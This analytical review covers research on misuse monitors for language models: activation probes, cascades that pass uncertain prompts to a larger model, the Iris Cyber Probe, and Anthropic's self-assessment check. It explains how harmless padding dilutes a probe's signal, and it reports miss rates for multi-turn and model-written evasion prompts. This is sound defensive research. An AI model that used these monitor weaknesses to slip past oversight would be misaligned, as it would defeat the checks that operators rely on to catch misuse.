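| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
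| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

### How long prompts dilute the signal

The linear probe gives each token a score $s_j$ and averages the scores over all $n$ tokens before applying the sigmoid:

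$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 4 and each harmless token scores −4. The request alone averages 4, which gives a 98.2% probability of harm. Adding 50 harmless tokens lowers the average to 0 and the probability to 50%. If the same request is in a 100,000-token prompt that is otherwise harmless, the average is −3.996 and the probability is 1.8%, the same to one decimal place as for a prompt with no harmful request. The probe then wrongly classifies the prompt as harmless with 98% confidence.

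An attention probe instead uses a weighted average, with larger weights for tokens that it has learned to treat as relevant. The problem still occurs, but only in longer prompts. If each token of the request has 1,000 times the weight of a harmless token, the request has 91% of the total weight in a 5,000-token prompt but only 5% in a 900,000-token prompt. In Kramár and colleagues' results, this design had a false positive rate of 0.0% and missed most attacks, which contradicts their statement in one passage that it raises too many alarms on long prompts.

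One remedy is to use the highest token score instead of the average. Adding harmless text can't lower the maximum, and in the test this probe missed 0.0% of long attacks. But longer prompts have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of crossing the threshold, the false alarm rate is 0.01% for 1,000-token prompts and 8.6% for 900,000-token prompts. In the test, 44% of harmless long prompts triggered a false alarm.

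The rolling-window probe takes the weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest of these averages. This compromise gives a single odd token less influence and distant text none. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further experiments. AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions, produced a similar design after about 2,500 attempts. Its probes also rely on the highest token scores.

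Training on long prompts worked at least as well but cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit into the memory of the machines that train the probes, so the machines have to move data in and out continually.

Other shifts remained difficult. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns and 42% of prompts that another model had written to get past the monitor. Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the model-written prompts. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

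### Passing uncertain prompts to a larger model

A cascade combines a classifier that needs little compute, here a probe, with a larger model. A prompt counts as harmless if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold $t_0$, and as an attack if the score is at or above an upper threshold $t_1$. Only prompts with scores in between go to the larger model. The probe abstains on these prompts, as classifiers do in malware detection, but a language model reviews them instead of an analyst. Anthropic reported in 2025 that probes worked well as the first stage of such a system, and *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe.

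Kramár and colleagues compare systems by a weighted average of their error rates on all the test sets. In their formula, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, although the published totals match a ratio of 25 to 1. The rolling-window probe has a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. They describe the best probes as better than the language models, but none of those probes has a lower error than Flash in the results table.

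The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The saving is large, but its exact size is unclear. Sending 8% of typical prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, while an appendix gives the share of prompts sent to Flash by the same cascade as about 3%.

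The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The error margins of most systems overlap. Kramár and colleagues also found the best cascade by trying different thresholds on the test data, which makes its error look somewhat lower than it would be on new prompts.

### Confident errors that never reach the larger model

The cascade relies on the probe being uncertain when it is wrong. For a given type of attack, the share that the system catches is

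$$P(\text{score} \ge t_1) + r \cdot P(t_0 < \text{score} < t_1)$$

where $r$ is the share of the passed-on attacks that the larger model recognises. Attacks with scores at or below $t_0$ do not appear in the formula, so the system misses them however good the larger model is.

Suppose the rolling-window probe receives 100 attacks of the type it misses 42% of the time, and the larger model confirms the 58 that the probe catches and detects 70% of any others it receives. If 30 of the 42 missed attacks have scores between the thresholds, the larger model detects 21 of them and the system catches 79 attacks in total. If only three do, the larger model detects about two and the system catches 60, even though the probe's error rate is the same.

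Kramár and colleagues do not report how many attacks scored at or below the lower threshold. These misses count towards the cascade's total error, which the study gives only as a weighted total over all the test sets. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the cascade catches 60% or 79% of the hardest attacks.

If the probe had passed a random 8% of prompts to Flash, the total weighted error would have been about 2.59%. The actual total was below 2.04%, so the prompts it passed on must have accounted for more than a fifth of the probe's weighted error. The probe's uncertainty therefore helped to locate mistakes, but up to three quarters of its weighted error could still lie outside the range that Flash checks.

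Dilution is likely to cause confident misses. In the earlier example, the linear probe gave a harmful 100,000-token prompt the same score as a harmless one, so any threshold that sends one to Flash also sends the other. Flash alone missed only 6% of long attacks, but a cascade using that probe would rarely have sent it any. The cascade therefore also needed a better probe architecture.

### One threshold on synthetic and deployment data

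*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, built for Reflection AI's language model Beam. The probe updates a running summary of the session at every token instead of averaging over the whole text. It was trained on over a million labelled passages from recorded sessions in which a model uses software tools. Because the labels mark individual passages, the probe can flag a harmful request without also flagging the model's refusal.

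With thresholds chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, Iris detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test sessions. Kimi K3, a large language model given the same passages as text, detected 72.7%. The comparison favours Iris somewhat, because it specialises in this task and was trained on labels made the same way as the test labels. On single requests from another benchmark, three language models separated harmful from harmless better than Iris at low false positive rates.

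The test sessions came from several sources. Some were synthetic, with an automated attacker trying to get harmful help from the model, some came from deployment, and the rest came from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. The thresholds were the same for all of them:

| Source | Harmful sessions detected, 1% setting | Harmless sessions flagged, 1% setting | Harmful sessions detected, 5% setting | Harmless sessions flagged, 5% setting |
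|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 92.1% | 0.2% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 1.8% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 3.6% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

At the stricter setting, Iris missed 8% of harmful synthetic sessions and 27% of harmful deployment sessions. It also raised more false alarms on the deployment data. No change of threshold could fix both problems, so the scores separated harmful from harmless sessions less well on the deployment data.

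The consequences are larger when harm is rare. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, about 31% of flagged sessions would be harmful at the error rates from the synthetic data, but only about 5% at those from the deployment data. False alarms also depend on what ordinary users do. Iris flagged only 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a public collection at the stricter setting, and that false-alarm rate would raise the 5% to about 45%. OpenAI's model card (2026) for a classifier of child sexual abuse images has separate sections for offline and online evaluation, including one on how to understand precision in operation.

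Alfano and colleagues also tested how much the training data matter. They trained one version of the probe only on synthetic sessions and another on a mixture that included deployment and vendor sessions, using about the same number of labelled passages for each. They measured performance by AUROC over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Tested on synthetic sessions | Tested on deployment and vendor sessions |
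|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixed | 0.930 | 0.836 |

A developer with only synthetic data would have measured 0.937 and had no reason to expect 0.698 on real data. Adding real sessions to the training data closed more than half of that gap and barely lowered the score on the synthetic test.

Here too, detection got worse as the amount of preceding text grew, for both the probes and the language models. Iris ranked passages best at every length, but only 29 sessions had more than 128,000 preceding tokens. The longer sessions may also have differed in content.

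In another test, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had already carried out against Beam. If every attack that Iris flagged by the end of the response is counted as blocked, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% at the 5% setting. The attacker had received no feedback from Iris, so this doesn't show how Iris would do against an attacker who adapts to it. Even without feedback, the attacker had achieved 16 of the 88 harmful goals with at least one attack that Iris did not flag.

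A language model labelled the data in this study by working through a fixed set of policy questions. When Alfano and colleagues inspected apparent false alarms in harmful sessions by hand, many of the passages seemed harmful, so the actual false positive rate may be lower than the published one. As with antivirus labels, when the labelling model and the probe both miss harm, the probe's verdict is counted as correct.

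### Reading a filter's score as a probability

Neither probe study reports a calibration error. Alfano and colleagues call their probes calibrated, meaning that they set the thresholds on validation data. The way they trained Iris implies that its raw scores would be much too high if read as probabilities. They gave harmful and harmless passages equal total weight in training, so even a perfectly fitted score of 90% would mean a 90% chance of harm only if half of all passages were harmful. If one in 1,000 is harmful and each class otherwise looks as it did in training, the correction for label shift turns 90% into 0.9%. Attacks also made up about 62% of the 3,175 training prompts that Kramár and colleagues list.

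The correction matters to anyone who uses the score to estimate how many alerts are real. It doesn't change how one probe ranks prompts by their probability of harm, or which prompts a cascade passes on once the operator has adjusted the thresholds.

The language models in the comparison were explicitly told to return the probability of harm as a percentage. At the 5% setting, Kimi K3's thresholds were 63 for users' requests and 73 for the model's own responses. About 73% of the passages it flagged were harmful according to the labels. That seems consistent with their scores, which ran from the thresholds up to 100, but it depends on the share of harmful passages in the test set, which was 21%. If one in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1% of the flagged passages would be harmful, although their scores would still be at least 63.

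Whole-number scores also make it harder to set a threshold precisely, because many passages receive the same score. At the 1% setting, Kimi K3 flagged 23 harmless validation sessions, although the target allowed 38, because the next lower threshold would have flagged more than 38.

Some of Kimi K3's errors had middling scores. In one session that Alfano and colleagues show, it scored a destructive request at 55 and the model's compliance at 50. Both passed as harmless, but a cascade that sent middling scores to a further check would have caught them. A single example doesn't show how often this happens.

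### A second check in operation

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response from the company's language model Claude, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude returns a priority for human review, a one-sentence explanation and the kind of harm, if any. The system has already processed and stored the conversation by then, so the assessment takes little extra computation.

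Since June, this check has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had silently missed. Anthropic runs this additional check on every conversation, whereas a cascade would run it only on those where its first classifier was uncertain.

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. These figures measure agreement between the two classifiers, so harm that both miss doesn't lower them.
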